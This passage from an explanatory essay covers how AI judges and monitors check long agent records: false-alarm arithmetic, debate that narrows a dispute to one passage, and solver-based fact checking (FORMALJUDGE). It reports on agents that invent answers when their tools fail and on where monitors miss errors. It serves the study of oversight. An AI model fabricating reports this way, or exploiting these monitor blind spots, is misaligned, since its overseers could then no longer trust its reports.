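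If retries correct 40 percent of wrong answers and make 10 percent of right ones wrong, retrying flagged answers improves accuracy only when π, the share of them that are wrong, is above 20 percent. At 11 percent, retrying 100 flagged answers would correct about four and make about nine right ones wrong.

Repeating each check can reduce false alarms. With three independent checks per step and a majority vote, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent falls to 0.03 percent, and the chance of flagging a correct 200-step run falls from 87 to 6 percent. Majority voting doesn't help with mistakes the judge usually misses, and the benefit is smaller if the judge makes the same errors each time.

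Checking each step separately also misses contradictions between steps. Step 12 of a proof might assume that x is positive and step 150 might set x to −2, though either step could be fine by itself. Comparing every pair among 200 steps takes 19,900 checks, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, a correct proof would produce 199 false alarms on average.

A solution can also be wrong even though every line in it is true. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, 67 percent of the failed maths solutions contained no false equation, often because they followed a wrong plan with correct arithmetic. General judges that read the whole solution are also worse at detecting errors of strategy than errors of calculation. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 23 percent for strategy errors and 36 percent for calculation errors.

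Even a justified flag may point to the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that the first step a checker rejects may be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. For example, an agent might copy a budget incorrectly in step 5 but not buy something too expensive until step 90. Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3 percent of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40 percent after a wrong one. A judge therefore has several chances to detect that a run has gone wrong, but still has to trace the problem to its source.

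### Narrowing a debate to one passage

Debate can reduce how much the judge has to read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they couldn't check in full. The debaters know the whole answer, and their exchange leads the judge to the point they disagree on.

Suppose a strong model writes a report of 100,000 tokens and a second instance objects to its conclusion. In each round, the objector picks the tenth of the remaining text that it thinks contains the error, and the author defends that part. After three rounds, they are arguing about 100 tokens, which a weak judge can read closely. If two distant passages contradict each other, the objector can quote both.

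The judge makes one decision instead of 200, so a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting an objection stays at 1 percent for the whole report. An objector who attacks a sound passage should lose, because the author can show the judge that the passage is sound. Irving and colleagues argued that, in theory, even a weak judge limited to polynomial time could decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is much larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

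"AI safety via debate" reports a far simpler experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59 to 89 percent. Language models have gained less from selected passages. In debates about articles hidden from the judges, the judges did better when they read the article themselves.

Narrowing works only if the objector can find the error. The judges tested on Traverse located the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed runs, and an objector with the same ability would often lead the debate to the wrong passage. Some failures also can't be traced to a single error. Rahman and colleagues found no decisive first mistake in about 43 percent of the runs that failed their task, where the failure built up gradually. The judge must also be able to assess the final passage. If a dispute requires specialist knowledge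 that the judge lacks, shortening it to 100 tokens won't help.

### Extracting facts for a solver

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading in a different way. Its system breaks a request into conditions and extracts the facts each condition depends on. Ordinary code reads numbers and dates directly from the record where it can. For the other facts, a language model answers a yes-or-no question and sees only the relevant part of the record. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then works out whether the facts meet all the conditions.

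In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The $750 total is within the budget, and each booking looks reasonable on its own. The solver compares the two dates and rejects the trip. It can detect this kind of contradiction however far apart the bookings are in the record, if the system extracts both dates and includes the rule that connects them.

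The main test of small judges used agents that had to read a file and report on it. In half of the runs, the tools had failed or returned irrelevant content, and the agent invented an answer. Ordinary model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters were 78 to 85 percent accurate on reports by 7B agents, but only 62 to 71 percent accurate on reports by 72B agents. With the solver, a 7B judge classified the 72B agents' reports with over 90 percent accuracy, and accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 percent for all sizes of agent.

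The test suited the method unusually well. The researchers had written 15 yes-or-no questions in advance, along with rules for combining the answers. Under one rule, a report is deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without mentioning the problem. This is almost exactly the definition of a deceptive report they used to build the test. The simplest ordinary judge was asked only whether the agent had been honest or deceptive, so some of the method's advantage may come from telling the system what to look for.

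The gain was smaller on bookings for travel, food delivery and other services, where the conditions vary more. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, the method was 64 to 82 percent accurate on these bookings, 5 to 12 points more than the same model judging directly. The reference verdicts in that test came from a vote among three leading models, including Opus 4.5.

The method assumes that someone can state all the important conditions as logical rules, that the system can find the evidence for each fact in a small part of the record, and that the language model extracts the facts correctly. The solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from the facts and rules it receives. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misread the record or broke the request into the wrong conditions.

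The test with the 7B judge also doesn't show that the method works on long records. The agents took at most ten steps, and the judge saw at most 3,000 tokens at a time. On a longer record with more conditions, errors in extracting facts would compound. If accuracy is 99 percent per fact and errors are independent, the chance of getting 200 facts all right is only 13 percent.
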